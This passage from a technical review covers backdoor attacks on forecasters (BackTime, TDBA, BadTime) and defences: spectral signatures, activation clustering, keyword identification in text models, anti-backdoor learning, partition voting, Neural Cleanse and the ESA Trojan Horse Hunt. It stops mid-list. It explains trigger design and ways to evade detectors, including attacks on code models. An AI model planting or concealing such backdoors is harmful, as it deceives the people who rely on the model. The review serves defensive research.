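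| Dataset | Random trigger | Copied trigger | BackTime | TDBA, reversed forecast | TDBA, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 13.42 | 7.39 | 23.22 | 3.48 | 3.68 |
| PEMS03 | 23.26 | 18.61 | 22.04 | 19.72 | 17.21 |
| PEMS04 | 32.04 | 38.54 | 30.75 | 27.40 | 27.85 |
| PEMS08 | 27.33 | 32.58 | 25.10 | 17.79 | 17.52 |
| ETTh1 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 2.74 | 2.22 | 2.90 |

The drop in target error from 23.22 to 3.48 on Weather is by far the largest, but BackTime did unusually badly there, worse even than the random trigger. The reversed-forecast version of TDBA also made ordinary forecasts worse, with a clean error of 15.63 compared with BackTime's 10.69. The graph version is better evidence because it reached a target error of 3.68 with a clean error of 10.81. On the other four datasets, the better version of TDBA had a target error 11% to 30% below BackTime's.

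The test suited TDBA because each channel in the test data had a random delay. Liu and colleagues trained a separate BackTime generator for each delay, with the same delay in every channel, and averaged the results. If all six delays were equally likely, each generator would have had the right delay for about one channel in six. The comparison therefore shows that TDBA can do something BackTime can't, but it doesn't show that TDBA is better at BackTime's own task. The table also has no results for an unpoisoned model, so it doesn't show how far any of the attacks moved the forecasts.

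Removing either of TDBA's additions weakened it badly. The figures below match the main results for Autoformer on PEMS03.

| Version | Full attack | Without delay weights | Without the new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed forecast | 18.25 | 35.34 | 29.48 |
| Graph | 16.94 | 30.64 | 28.99 |

BackTime has neither addition, yet its target error in the same test was 18.28. The ablations thus show that TDBA's parts depend on each other, but they don't explain why TDBA does slightly better than BackTime on this model.

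The delays are also short, at most 25 minutes for traffic readings taken every five minutes. Liu and colleagues motivate the attack with an example in which the delays range from half an hour to two and a half hours, which would require a longer forecast.

### Why a short trigger fades

Researchers usually call a forecast long-term if it covers 96 steps or more. With hourly data, 96 steps are four days and 720 steps are 30 days.

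Suppose a simple model predicts each value as 0.9 times the one before. Raising the last reading by 10 raises the forecast 12 steps ahead by 10 × 0.9¹² = 2.8, but the forecast 96 steps ahead by only 0.0004. Neural forecasters can learn longer-range dependencies, but a brief change in the readings is usually of little use for predicting the distant future, so ordinary training does little to make distant forecasts depend on one.

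The false values are also few. In the default setup of *BadTime*, the attacker poisons 10% of the training windows and targets one channel, and the target pattern fills 52 of the 96 forecast steps. In a dataset with seven channels, the false values make up 0.10 × 1/7 × 52/96, or 0.8%, of all the values the model learns to predict. In the Electricity dataset, which has 321 channels, they make up less than 0.02%.

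BadTime deals with the fading by choosing where the trigger goes. A small network scores how strongly each channel is linked to the target channel, and the attack splits its trigger between the two highest-scoring channels. For each one, it finds the lag, up to 50 steps, at which the channel's earlier values correlate best with the target channel's later ones. Temperature, for example, can affect electricity demand several hours later. If the best lag is 20, a 14-step piece of the trigger starts 20 steps before the forecast and ends six steps before it.

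The lag is chosen to suit the start of the target pattern. To make the model learn all of it, BadTime changes the loss:

loss = [error on clean windows] + a · [error on the target channel in poisoned windows] + [error on the other channels in poisoned windows]

Each bracket is an average over its own values, so the weight of the second bracket does not depend on how rare the poison is. Suppose a model is off by 1 on every false value in the seven-channel example, and the loss uses only absolute errors. Correcting those errors would lower an average over all values by 0.008. It would lower the second bracket by 52/96 = 0.54, and the total loss by 0.22 with a = 0.4, the value used for TimesNet on ETTh1. The third bracket keeps the forecasts for the other channels accurate when the trigger is present.

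The attack also poisons both windows whose real future already resembles the target pattern and windows whose real future is most unlike it. If it poisoned only one kind, the model might link the pattern to whatever those windows have in common instead of to the trigger.

### Results up to 720 steps

*BadTime* compares the attack with BackTime on seven datasets and six forecasting models, using 96-step forecasts. Its target error covers the whole forecast for the target channel, including the 44 steps after the pattern, where the forecast is compared with the real future values. These errors are on a different scale from those in the BackTime paper. The table shows averages over the seven datasets.

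| Model | Target error, no attack | BackTime | BadTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoformer | 0.744 | 0.760 | 0.400 |
| Mamba | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.332 |
| TimesNet | 0.704 | 0.705 | 0.265 |
| iTransformer | 0.702 | 0.689 | 0.189 |
| TSMixer | 0.788 | 0.609 | 0.304 |
| TimeMixer | 0.700 | 0.565 | 0.237 |

Over all 42 combinations, the average target error was 0.673 for BackTime and 0.288 for BadTime, and BadTime had the lower error in every combination. The average without an attack was 0.725, so BackTime had little effect at this length except on TSMixer and TimeMixer.

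BadTime raised the average clean error by only 0.7%, but this average combines larger changes that partly cancel out, such as a 4% rise for Mamba and a 5% fall for TSMixer. The error rose by no more than 0.05 in any single combination.

The evidence for longer forecasts is much thinner, because it comes from one model, TimesNet, on one dataset, ETTh1:

| Forecast steps | Target error, no attack | BackTime | BadTime |
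|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.336 |
| 192 | 0.848 | 0.768 | 0.465 |
| 336 | 0.904 | 0.781 | 0.467 |
| 720 | 0.960 | 0.857 | 0.505 |

At a horizon of 720 steps, the target pattern is 396 hours long, or more than two weeks, and the trigger has only 28 readings. The attack still roughly halved the target error. *BadTime* claims to extend the attackable horizon sixtyfold, from 12 steps to 720, but 12 is the length at which Lin and colleagues tested BackTime, and they did not show that it fails at longer horizons.

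### How much comes from controlling the training

The comparison between BackTime and BadTime is uneven because BackTime's attacker only supplies data, while BadTime's runs the victim's training, like the dishonest training provider that Gu and colleagues analysed.

That control makes the separate loss terms possible and lets the attacker edit one training window without changing the windows that overlap it. The trigger adapts to the model the victim will use, so the attacker needs no surrogate. The attacker adjusts two of the loss weights by hand for each dataset and model.

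BackTime also lost one of its strengths in this test, because its generator uses similarities between target channels and there was only one.

The ablations give some idea of how much the extra control matters. The results are averages over three runs with TimesNet on ETTh1, except for the last two rows, which are single runs.

| Version | Target error |
|---|---|
| Full BadTime | 0.312 |
| Randomly chosen windows | 0.408 |
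| Trigger pieces at random times | 0.435 |
| Trigger pieces at the end of the window | 0.445 |
| Fixed random trigger | 0.525 |
| Ordinary loss | 0.561 |
| Randomly chosen trigger channels | 0.589 |
| BackTime | 0.750 |
| No attack | 0.781 |

An attacker who controlled training did far better with even a fixed random trigger than BackTime did with its optimised one, although the random trigger also raised the clean error from 0.424 to 0.504. Replacing BadTime's loss with an ordinary one removed more than half of its advantage over BackTime. *BadTime* doesn't test the two attacks with the same attacker powers, which a fair comparison would require.

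The evidence for spreading the trigger over several channels is weaker than it appears in the table. The two highest-scoring channels usually include the target channel, but a random pair of the seven channels omits it five times in seven. The poor result for random channels may therefore mostly show that the trigger should be in the target channel. In a separate test, the target error was 0.363 with the trigger in one channel and 0.336 with it in two, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. The evidence for the lags is stronger, because placing the pieces at random times or at the end of the window raised the error by about 40%.

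BadTime's trigger was hard for anomaly detectors to find. Averaged over the six models, USAD and GDN had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.63 on triggered inputs, and they caught at most 8% of these inputs at a threshold that flags 5% of clean data. These figures are not directly comparable with BackTime's, because BadTime's victim never receives the poisoned training data and the detectors therefore had only the trigger to find, without the target patterns.

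### Forecast error and the cost of a bad decision

All the results so far measure an attack by the size of the forecasting errors it causes. But people use forecasts to make decisions, and the harm from a bad decision may depend little on the size of the error that led to it.

Suppose a bus company sends a second bus whenever it expects more than 50 passengers. If the forecast is 60 and 80 people turn up, the error is 20, but the company has still sent the second bus. If the forecast is 48 and 55 turn up, the error is only 7, but the company has sent one bus and some passengers may not get on.

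Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, found the same mismatch in simulations of electricity distribution. Their attack changed the forecasts less than BackTime did but caused a larger loss in the decisions that relied on them. It is designed to increase that loss directly rather than to produce a pattern chosen in advance. However, the attacker has to know something about how the victim uses the forecasts, which neither BackTime nor BadTime requires.

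A low target error therefore shows that an attacker can control a forecast, but not how much harm this does, and an attack that looks weak by this measure could still be very harmful. Ranking attacks by harm requires a model of the decisions based on the forecast, which will differ between users.

### What remains a laboratory assumption

BackTime, TDBA and BadTime tested their attacks by writing triggers into stored series. On PEMS03, a real attacker using BackTime's usual settings would have to alter the live readings of 107 road sensors at once. TDBA's tests used a new random set of channels for each insertion, so an attacker doing the same would need access to practically all 358 sensors.

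A BadTime attacker needs to control only two channels, but for longer. Each piece of the trigger lasts 14 steps, which is 14 hours in the hourly datasets. In the Exchange dataset, which records daily exchange rates, the attacker would have to falsify a published rate for 14 days, and anyone could check it against another source. *TimeGuard* calls BadTime's threat model less practical than BackTime's because the attacker needs full control of training. *TimeGuard* also objects that the attacker must control all the input channels, but this objection does not apply to the current version of BadTime.

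An attacker may be able to prepare the trigger in advance. *TimeGuard* tested a forecasting version of FreqBack that learns one trigger and reuses it. Without any defence, its average target error was 14.7 on PEMS03, 13.4 on Weather and 0.75 on ETTm1, compared with 14.2, 15.9 and 0.81 for BackTime.

The attacker also has to know which channels the model will use as input. Someone who runs the victim's training knows this, but someone who poisons a public dataset can only assume that the victim will use the poisoned channels and keep drawing them from the same sensors. If the victim drops one of those channels or replaces it with another source, the complete trigger may never reach the model.

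The evidence comes from a small group of public benchmarks. *BadTime* trains each model on the first 60% or 70% of a series and tests it on the last 20%, and Liu and colleagues use a similar split. The training and test data therefore come from the same sensors, recorded in the same way. These experiments don't measure how well a backdoor would survive if an operator recalibrated the sensors or retrained the model on new readings.

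## Filtering poisoned data and training despite it

A developer who trains their own model can filter the training data or change how the model learns from it. These defenses can stop attackers who only supply data, as in BackTime, but not those who control the training, as in BadTime.

Many of these defences rely on differences in how a network handles clean and poisoned examples, such as its internal activity or how fast it learns them. Another approach leaves the poisoned examples in the training data and limits how much any one example can change the trained model.

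### Spectral signatures

A small patch changes an image much less than two photographs of birds differ from each other, so a search for outliers among the pixels finds little. But a backdoored network has learned to respond strongly to the patch. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, therefore looked for outliers among the network's representations, the lists of numbers that one of its later layers computes for each image. Their filter works as follows:

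1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the representations R(x) of all images with that label and subtract their average, R̄.
3. Find the direction v along which the results vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along v.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

The score in step 4 is

score of x = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

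Suppose 190 clean images lie at 0 along v and 10 poisoned ones lie at 10. The average is 0.5, so each clean image scores 0.25 and each poisoned one scores 90.25. The defender must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the filter removes 1.5 times that many images. With a limit of 10, it removes all 10 poisoned images and five clean ones.

The filter needs the two groups to lie far enough apart. Tran and colleagues proved that a cutoff along v separates nearly all of the poison from the clean data if

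‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The two μs are the average representations of the groups, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. With σ = 1, the proof requires the averages to be at least 7.7 apart if 10% of the class is poisoned, and 24.5 apart if 1% is. Rare poison adds less to the variance, so it has to be further from the clean data to determine v. The filter can still work when the gap is smaller, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

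In the main tests on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. The filter removed all of them in nine of 16 cases. After retraining, the attack success rate was at most one percentage point higher than for a network trained on clean data. The filter did worst on the weakest backdoor, which had worked only 74% of the time before filtering. It missed 57 of the 250 images, but those were too few to restore the backdoor.

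**Activation clustering.** Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, use similar information but don't need an upper bound on the amount of poison. They compress the activity of the last hidden layer to ten numbers per example and split the examples of each label into two clusters. The method produces two clusters even when all the examples are clean, so the defender must check whether one of them is poisoned. The most reliable check was to train a new model without one cluster and have it classify the examples left out. If the new model classifies most of a cluster's "speed limit" examples as stop signs, the cluster is probably poisoned.

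With 10% of the MNIST data poisoned, the clusters separated clean from poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clusters based on pixels. The separation was perfect for road signs and film reviews. These cases were easy because roughly 10% or more of each poisoned class was poisoned data and the triggers were fixed patches or a fixed word.

### Poison that resembles clean data

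Chen, Carvalho and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to evade their method by poisoning data alone. The attacker would have to produce examples that resemble the target class inside a network whose design they don't know.

Other attacks soon came close to doing that. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on a clean-label attack whose poisoned images have representations close to those of the target class. Of the 800 images, 100 were poisoned, and the filter could remove 135. Although the researchers had told it which class to search, it found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes and almost half in its best case.

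Simpler attacks can also be hard to filter. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the representations of clean and poisoned images don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10. When Li, Koren and colleagues compared the two filters on six attacks, both did well against the two with fixed triggers and poorly against the other four, which spread the trigger over the whole image.

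Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, set out to break the assumption behind both filters, that a network represents poisoned and clean images differently. They first confirmed that this assumption held for a wide range of existing attacks. They then designed poisoned data that weaken the link between the trigger and the target label, which makes the network less likely to represent the poisoned images differently. Varied triggers kept the attack success rate high. Their attacker only supplies data, which is the threat model these filters are meant for.

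*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature. If 50 photographs labelled "cat" contain a red cushion, an attacker may have added the cushion, or cats may often be photographed on red cushions. Every filter therefore depends on some assumption about how poison differs from natural data, and an attacker can try to violate that assumption. The paper's own detector assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set.

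Researchers have also applied spectral signatures to models that read computer code, which is a sequence like text. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) reports that the method had detected fixed triggers well in simple code models, and tests it with several directions of high variance instead of one. According to *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), code models still need a good defence. Every attack it tested succeeded 100% of the time, even at a poisoning rate of 1%, and a developer comparing models could prefer the poisoned one.

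### Finding the trigger word

In text, a defender can look for the trigger itself. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*, Chen and Dai (2020) designed a defence (BKI) against their own trigger-sentence attack. They assumed that trigger words have an unusually large effect on the LSTM's hidden state, the list of numbers the network outputs after each word.

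BKI gives the word at position i a score with two parts:

f = ‖hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖h_last − h′_last‖

The first part is the change in the hidden state h when the network reads the word. The second is the change in the final hidden state when the defender deletes the word and runs the text again. Each part is the largest change in any single number in the state. If reading a word moves the state from (0.1, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.3), the first part is 0.7. If deleting it moves the final state from (0.9, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.5), the second is 0.5, and f, their sum, is 1.2.

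The defender keeps the five highest-scoring words of each text as its keywords. A word that is a keyword in many texts with the same label is suspicious, so BKI ranks each pair of keyword and label by

average f · log₁₀(count) · log₁₀((0.1·n)² / count)

Here n is the number of training texts, and count is the number of texts with that label in which the word is a keyword. The two logarithms favour words that are neither very rare nor extremely common. With 25,000 texts, their product is 11.1 for a word that is a keyword in 500 texts and 2.0 for one that is a keyword in two. BKI removes every text that has the top-ranked word as a keyword, and the defender then retrains the model. When the trigger in film reviews was "time flies like an arrow", the top-ranked word was "flies", and removing the reviews with that keyword eliminated 98.4% of the poisoned reviews.

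Chen and Dai tested six trigger sentences on each of four datasets:

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Success before | Poisoned texts removed | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 2% | 98.0–99.8% | 98.0–100% | 9.7–14.7% |
| DBpedia encyclopedia entries | 2% | 97.4–100% | 97.5–100% | 0–2.1% |
| 20 Newsgroups posts | 3% | 92.6–96.5% | 91.8–99.8% | 1.0–2.5% |
| Reuters news | 4% | 97.5–99.9% | 95.0–100% | 0.3–11.7% |

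The remaining attack success on film reviews is probably not due to the backdoor, since the retrained models also misclassified about 13% of clean reviews. At least 90% of the texts that BKI removed were poisoned. On datasets without poison, it removed 0.9% to 6.9% of the texts, and accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

BKI assumes there is only one backdoor. If an attacker planted two unrelated trigger sentences, BKI could remove only one unless the defender repeated the whole procedure. Syntactic and stylistic triggers would also be harder to find with BKI. Chen and Dai did not test either case.

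### Unlearning what the network learns first

Li, Koren and colleagues found that networks usually learn poisoned images faster than clean ones, which led to a defence called Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL). ABL treats a low loss early in training as a sign of poisoning, whereas TRIM, the defence for regression, treats the points with the smallest errors as clean.

A low loss is a poor guide by itself, since some clean images are easy too. ABL therefore widens the gap with a modified loss for the first 20 passes through the data:

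sign(L − 0.5) · L

Training lowers an image's loss as usual when it is above 0.5, but flips the sign of its gradient when the loss is below 0.5, which pushes the loss back up. The losses of clean images hover around 0.5, but poisoned images are so easy to learn that their losses still fall well below it. ABL then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss. For the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, all of the isolated images were poisoned, compared with 26% when Li, Koren and colleagues used an ordinary loss.

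The network then trains on all the data for another 60 passes to recover its accuracy. In the last 20 passes, it unlearns the isolated images by minimising

[average loss on the other images] − [average loss on the isolated images]

At a poisoning rate of 10%, CIFAR-10 has 5,000 poisoned images, but ABL isolates only 500 images. Deleting those 500 and retraining from scratch left the patch attack's success rate at 100%, because thousands of poisoned images remained. Unlearning the same 500 cut the success rate to 3%. All the poisoned images share the same link between trigger and label, so breaking it on a few also breaks it for the rest.

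Against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL lowered the average success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%, and clean accuracy rose slightly. It was weakest against an attack that mixes features of existing classes, which still succeeded 29.8% of the time, followed by attacks with image-specific triggers (18.5%) and blended triggers (16.2%). ABL still worked fairly well when half the data were poisoned, but when 70% were poisoned, two of the four attacks tested succeeded more than 60% of the time.

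An attacker could try to make the poison harder to learn. Li, Koren and colleagues said nobody yet knew how to do this without controlling the training, and left it as an open question. The assumption can fail even when the attacker isn't trying to break it, as in the cases from *BackdoorBench*.

*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) tested its defence against an attacker who tries to evade it. In its final stage, the defence separates examples by how much their loss falls, so the attacker optimised a trigger to make the fall similar for clean and poisoned images. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time on an undefended model and 1.4% of the time with the defence, while clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 93.6%. This is encouraging, but the attacker designed the trigger using a clean model they had trained, and a better adaptive attack may exist.

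### A second output head

*End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* introduces E2ABL, which replaces ABL's separate stages with a network that has two output heads. The main head sits at the end of the network as usual, and the second is attached to the early layers, which are enough to recognise a simple trigger but not to learn the whole task.

The second head first trains alone for two passes. E2ABL then scores each example by how fast its loss falls, dividing the first drop by 1, the second by 4, the third by 9 and so on, and adding the results. If an example's loss goes from 2.3 to 0.3 to 0.1, its score is 2.0 + 0.2/4 = 2.05. If the loss goes from 2.3 to 1.9 to 1.5, the score is 0.5. E2ABL trains the second head on the fifth of the data with the highest scores and the main head on the rest. It updates this split after every pass and discards the second head at the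 end.

E2ABL also passes the most suspicious 1% of examples to the main head, with new labels. It treats the second head's most common prediction for these examples as the attacker's target label, and replaces that label with the main head's top prediction among the other classes. For dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10, 63% to 89% of the new labels were correct. For clean-label attacks, none were correct, because the original labels had been right. The new labels still broke the link between the trigger and the target class.

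The tests used nine attacks on CIFAR-10, five on German traffic signs, and three on each of three time-series datasets: spoken Arabic digits, heartbeats (ECG5000) and hand gestures (UWave). All the attacks had a poisoning rate of 10%. The table gives averages over the attacks.

| Dataset | Success, no defence | ABL | E2ABL | Clean accuracy, no defence | ABL | E2ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
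| CIFAR-10 | 98.6% | 8.6% | 5.8% | 85.6% | 85.5% | 86.1% |
| Traffic signs | 99.3% | 7.6% | 4.6% | 96.9% | 95.4% | 95.9% |
| Arabic digits | 92.4% | 9.4% | 6.5% | 75.0% | 81.5% | 82.9% |
| ECG5000 | 91.0% | 4.2% | 3.1% | 90.9% | 92.4% | 95.7% |
| UWave | 92.6% | 6.3% | 5.7% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 90.7% |

Most of the protection comes from ABL's original idea, which needed almost no change to work on time-series classifiers. On time series, the second head lowered the attack success rate by another 1.6 points on average and raised clean accuracy by 2.9 points, but made training take about 25% longer.

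E2ABL was also weaker against TSBA than the averages suggest. Both versions of TimeTrojan succeeded less than 3% of the time, but TSBA's series-specific triggers succeeded 16.9% of the time on Arabic digits, 8.6% on ECG5000 and 14.6% on UWave. E2ABL is also sensitive to mistakes in the split. On CIFAR-10, even fewer than five poisoned images in the main head's data noticeably raised the success rate. None of these attacks was designed to get past E2ABL, so the results don't show how well it would work against an attacker who made the trigger slower to learn.

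*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) also sends clean and poisoned features to different branches of a network, and includes a test of this kind. The attacker tried to make the features of poisoned CIFAR-10 images resemble those of clean ones. The attack succeeded 80.8% of the time without the defence and 1.9% with it. It also reduced the undefended model's accuracy on clean images, which was only 75.6%, compared with 90.0% for the defended model. The paper suggests that making the features similar depends on a special training loss, which the attacker can't impose when the defender trains the model.

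### A guarantee by majority vote

A defender can limit how many models the poison affects without knowing what it looks like. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. It uses a fixed formula, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, to assign each image to a part. Adding or removing one image therefore changes only one part and at most one vote.

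Suppose 100 models vote on an image, 60 for "stop sign" and 40 for "speed limit". Each model that the attacker wins over takes one vote from the first class and gives one to the second, so the gap of 20 shrinks by two. After nine changes the vote is 51 to 49, and "stop sign" still wins. After ten it is 50 to 50. The result is therefore safe against nine added or removed images, or ten if ties go to "stop sign". In Levine and Feizi's version, ties go to the class with the lower number:

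tolerated changes = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2, rounded down

Here t is 0 if the winning class has a lower number than the runner-up, and 1 otherwise. With more than two classes, the defender computes the result for each rival class and uses the smallest.

Altering an image in place counts as two changes, because the image leaves one part of the training data and may enter another. The 60 to 40 vote therefore tolerates nine added images but only four altered ones, or five if ties favour the winner. The count also assumes that training examples are separate, but a forecaster's training windows overlap.

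The guarantee covers backdoors as well as poisoning without a trigger. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), covering backdoors assumes that the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. An adaptive attacker gains nothing from knowing the defence, since the proof allows any kind of poison. An attack can succeed only if it uses more poison than the guarantee covers, and even then it may fail.

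This lowers accuracy because each model trains on only a small part of the data. The last column of the table gives the number of added or removed images at which half of the test images are still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
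| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On CIFAR-10, the best of these guarantees covers nine images, and accuracy is more than 20 points below the roughly 92% that Tran and colleagues' ordinary network reached. Turner and colleagues needed about 75 stamped images for a working backdoor, so the guarantee covers far too few images to stop a realistic attack. MNIST is easy enough to learn from a few dozen images, and there the vote tolerates changes equal to 0.8% of the training set with little loss of accuracy.

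The trade-off is much better if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn general features from all the images without using their labels. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version was 89.0% accurate and tolerated 392 changed labels. It doesn't help against a patch attack, which also changes the images.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example in several models according to a fixed pattern. Better voting schemes may not improve it much further. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the amount of poison that any training method can withstand. If it is true, both voting schemes are already within a constant factor of that limit, provided the individual models learn from as few examples as possible.

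## Recovering a hidden trigger from a trained model

Someone who downloads a trained model can't filter its training data or change how it was trained, but they can still try to recover the trigger by searching for an input change that makes the model misbehave. This method is called trigger inversion. If it succeeds, it can reveal both that the model has a backdoor and what activates it.

### The smallest change that reaches a class

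*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a test for image classifiers that requires only the model and some correctly labelled clean images. Making a classifier assign every image to class 7 normally takes a large change, because it must outweigh whatever each image shows. But if a backdoor makes the classifier assign any image with a 4 × 4 white square to class 7, the smallest change needed is no larger than that square.

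The search describes a possible trigger with a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for how far the pattern replaces the image there:

triggered image = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

For each class t, the defender looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

[average over clean images of L(f(triggered image), t)] + λ·|m|

The first term is small when the model assigns the triggered images to class t. The size of the mask, |m|, is the sum of its values, so a mask that fully replaces 16 pixels has a size of 16. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the model still assigned more than 99% of the clean images to class t once the trigger was added.

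The defender then checks whether one class has an unusually small mask. Suppose the masks for five classes have sizes 15, 66, 70, 76 and 80. The median size is 70. The distances from it are 55, 4, 0, 6 and 10, and their median is 6. The anomaly index of a class is its distance divided by 1.4826 times the median distance. The factor 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. For the first class, the index is 55 / (1.4826 × 6) = 6.2. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

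Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers. Four were trained on data that was 10% to 20% poisoned, with a white square as the trigger. The other two were face-recognition models with triggers designed to activate particular neurons. The highest anomaly index was above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in every clean one, and the test always flagged the true target class. It also flagged 23 untargeted classes in a face model with 1,283 classes, and one in another face model.

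The recovered trigger can differ from the attacker's. The recovered white squares were in the right place but slightly too small, with a mask size of 12 instead of 16 on MNIST. In one of the neuron-based models, the recovered trigger was in a different part of the image and had a mask size of 311 instead of 3,481. Each recovered trigger still worked on more than 97.5% of images. A network may not learn the exact pattern it was trained on, and the search removes pixels that aren't needed to activate the backdoor.

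### Triggers that defeat the size test

A large trigger can escape detection by the anomaly index. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on German traffic signs beyond 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, the index fell below the detection threshold of 2. The limit was 18% on MNIST and 39% in the face model with 1,283 classes, where moving an image into a class without a backdoor takes a larger change. A trigger can be large without being conspicuous. A faint pattern blended over a whole image at α = 0.2 has a mask value of 0.2 at every pixel, so its total mask value equals that of a solid patch covering a fifth of the image.

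The search also assumes that one mask and pattern work on every input, so it can miss triggers that vary by input, such as those of Nguyen and Tran or TSBA. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that searches for a fixed pattern also miss triggers such as a change in an image's style.

An attacker can hide the outlier by planting many backdoors. Once more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign classes had their own triggers, small masks were no longer unusual enough for the test to flag, although the search still recovered each trigger. If a trigger works only on images from one class, the defender has to search every pair of classes, which multiplies the search time. A single search of the large face model already took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that dropped unlikely classes early.

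### A forecaster has no classes to search

Neural Cleanse can try every target because a classifier has a limited number of classes. This doesn't work for a forecaster, which can output any sequence of numbers and has no classes to compare. A changed forecast also isn't suspicious in itself, since a forecast should change when the input does.

The European Space Agency ran the Trojan Horse Hunt, a contest on this problem, from May to August 2025. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The 217 teams received 45 forecasting models for telemetry, the measurements that a spacecraft sends to Earth, and had to reconstruct the trigger in each. The organisers asked for the trigger's shape because a model may also react strongly to a pattern that is not a trigger. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations*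 (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new sequence of commands to a satellite, which an engineer could recognise from its shape.

The data were three channels from 14 years of one mission, averaged over ten-minute intervals, which gave 736,417 time steps. The organisers first trained a clean N-HiTS, a network that combines forecasts made at several time scales. It takes 400 steps as input and predicts the next 400, or just under three days.

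They then fine-tuned a copy of this model for each trigger. A trigger was a run of 75 values in each of the three channels, often zero in one or two of them, which the organisers added to the telemetry. They fine-tuned on two stretches of data, each a thirtieth of the full series. The first was clean, and the second had the same trigger at regular intervals of 400 steps. The model learned that one copy of the trigger leads to another:

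f(X + T) ≈ f(X) + T

Here X is a clean window, T is the trigger and f is the poisoned model. The target pattern is therefore the trigger itself, added to the normal forecast. Kotowski and colleagues emphasise that they poisoned only a thirtieth of the original dataset, but that portion made up half of the data used for fine-tuning. They also discarded triggers that the model failed to learn, so the contest covers only backdoors that worked. One of the 45 models, number 37, had no trigger and served as a check for false alarms.

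The teams had the clean data and the clean model. They also knew the length of the triggers and that the poisoned models repeat the triggers, so they did not have to search separately for the target pattern.

**The score.** The organisers compared each reconstruction with the true trigger at all 225 values:

error = average of min(|true value − submitted value| / range, 1)

The range is the trigger's highest value minus its lowest, counting zero as one of the values so that a constant trigger doesn't have a range of zero. A perfect answer has an error of 0, but an empty answer, with every value set to zero, can also score fairly well. For example, a sine wave of amplitude 0.05 in one of three channels has a range of 0.1 and an average absolute value of 0.032. An empty answer is off by 0.32 of the range in that channel and correct in the other two, so its average error across the channels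 is about 0.11. Over the 30 models that decided the final ranking, an empty answer had an average error of 0.173.

**The baseline.** The organisers supplied an adaptation of Neural Cleanse that looks for the trigger with the lowest value of

−1.5·[change in the forecast] + 2·[difference between the triggered input and its forecast] − 0.5·[size of the trigger]

The first term favours triggers with a strong effect, and the second favours forecasts that follow the shape of the input. The third rewards large triggers, because the search might otherwise settle on an empty one. Neural Cleanse, by contrast, penalises large triggers. The baseline's average error was 0.150, only slightly lower than the error for an empty answer.

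### How the best teams found the triggers

The winner, AmbrosM, used the fact that the models repeat their triggers. If G(δ) is the change in the forecast when a candidate δ is added to the input, the true trigger should satisfy G(T) ≈ T. AmbrosM looked for candidates with a high value of

‖G(δ)‖ / (‖G(δ) − δ‖^1.3 + 0.0001)

The top is large when the candidate has a strong effect, and the bottom is small when the forecast copies it well. Suppose one candidate changes the forecast by 0.4 and the copy is off by 0.1. Its value is about 8. A candidate with an effect of 0.1 and a copy that is off by 0.4 has a value of about 0.3. An empty trigger has a value of 0, so the search avoids it. The full method had five steps:

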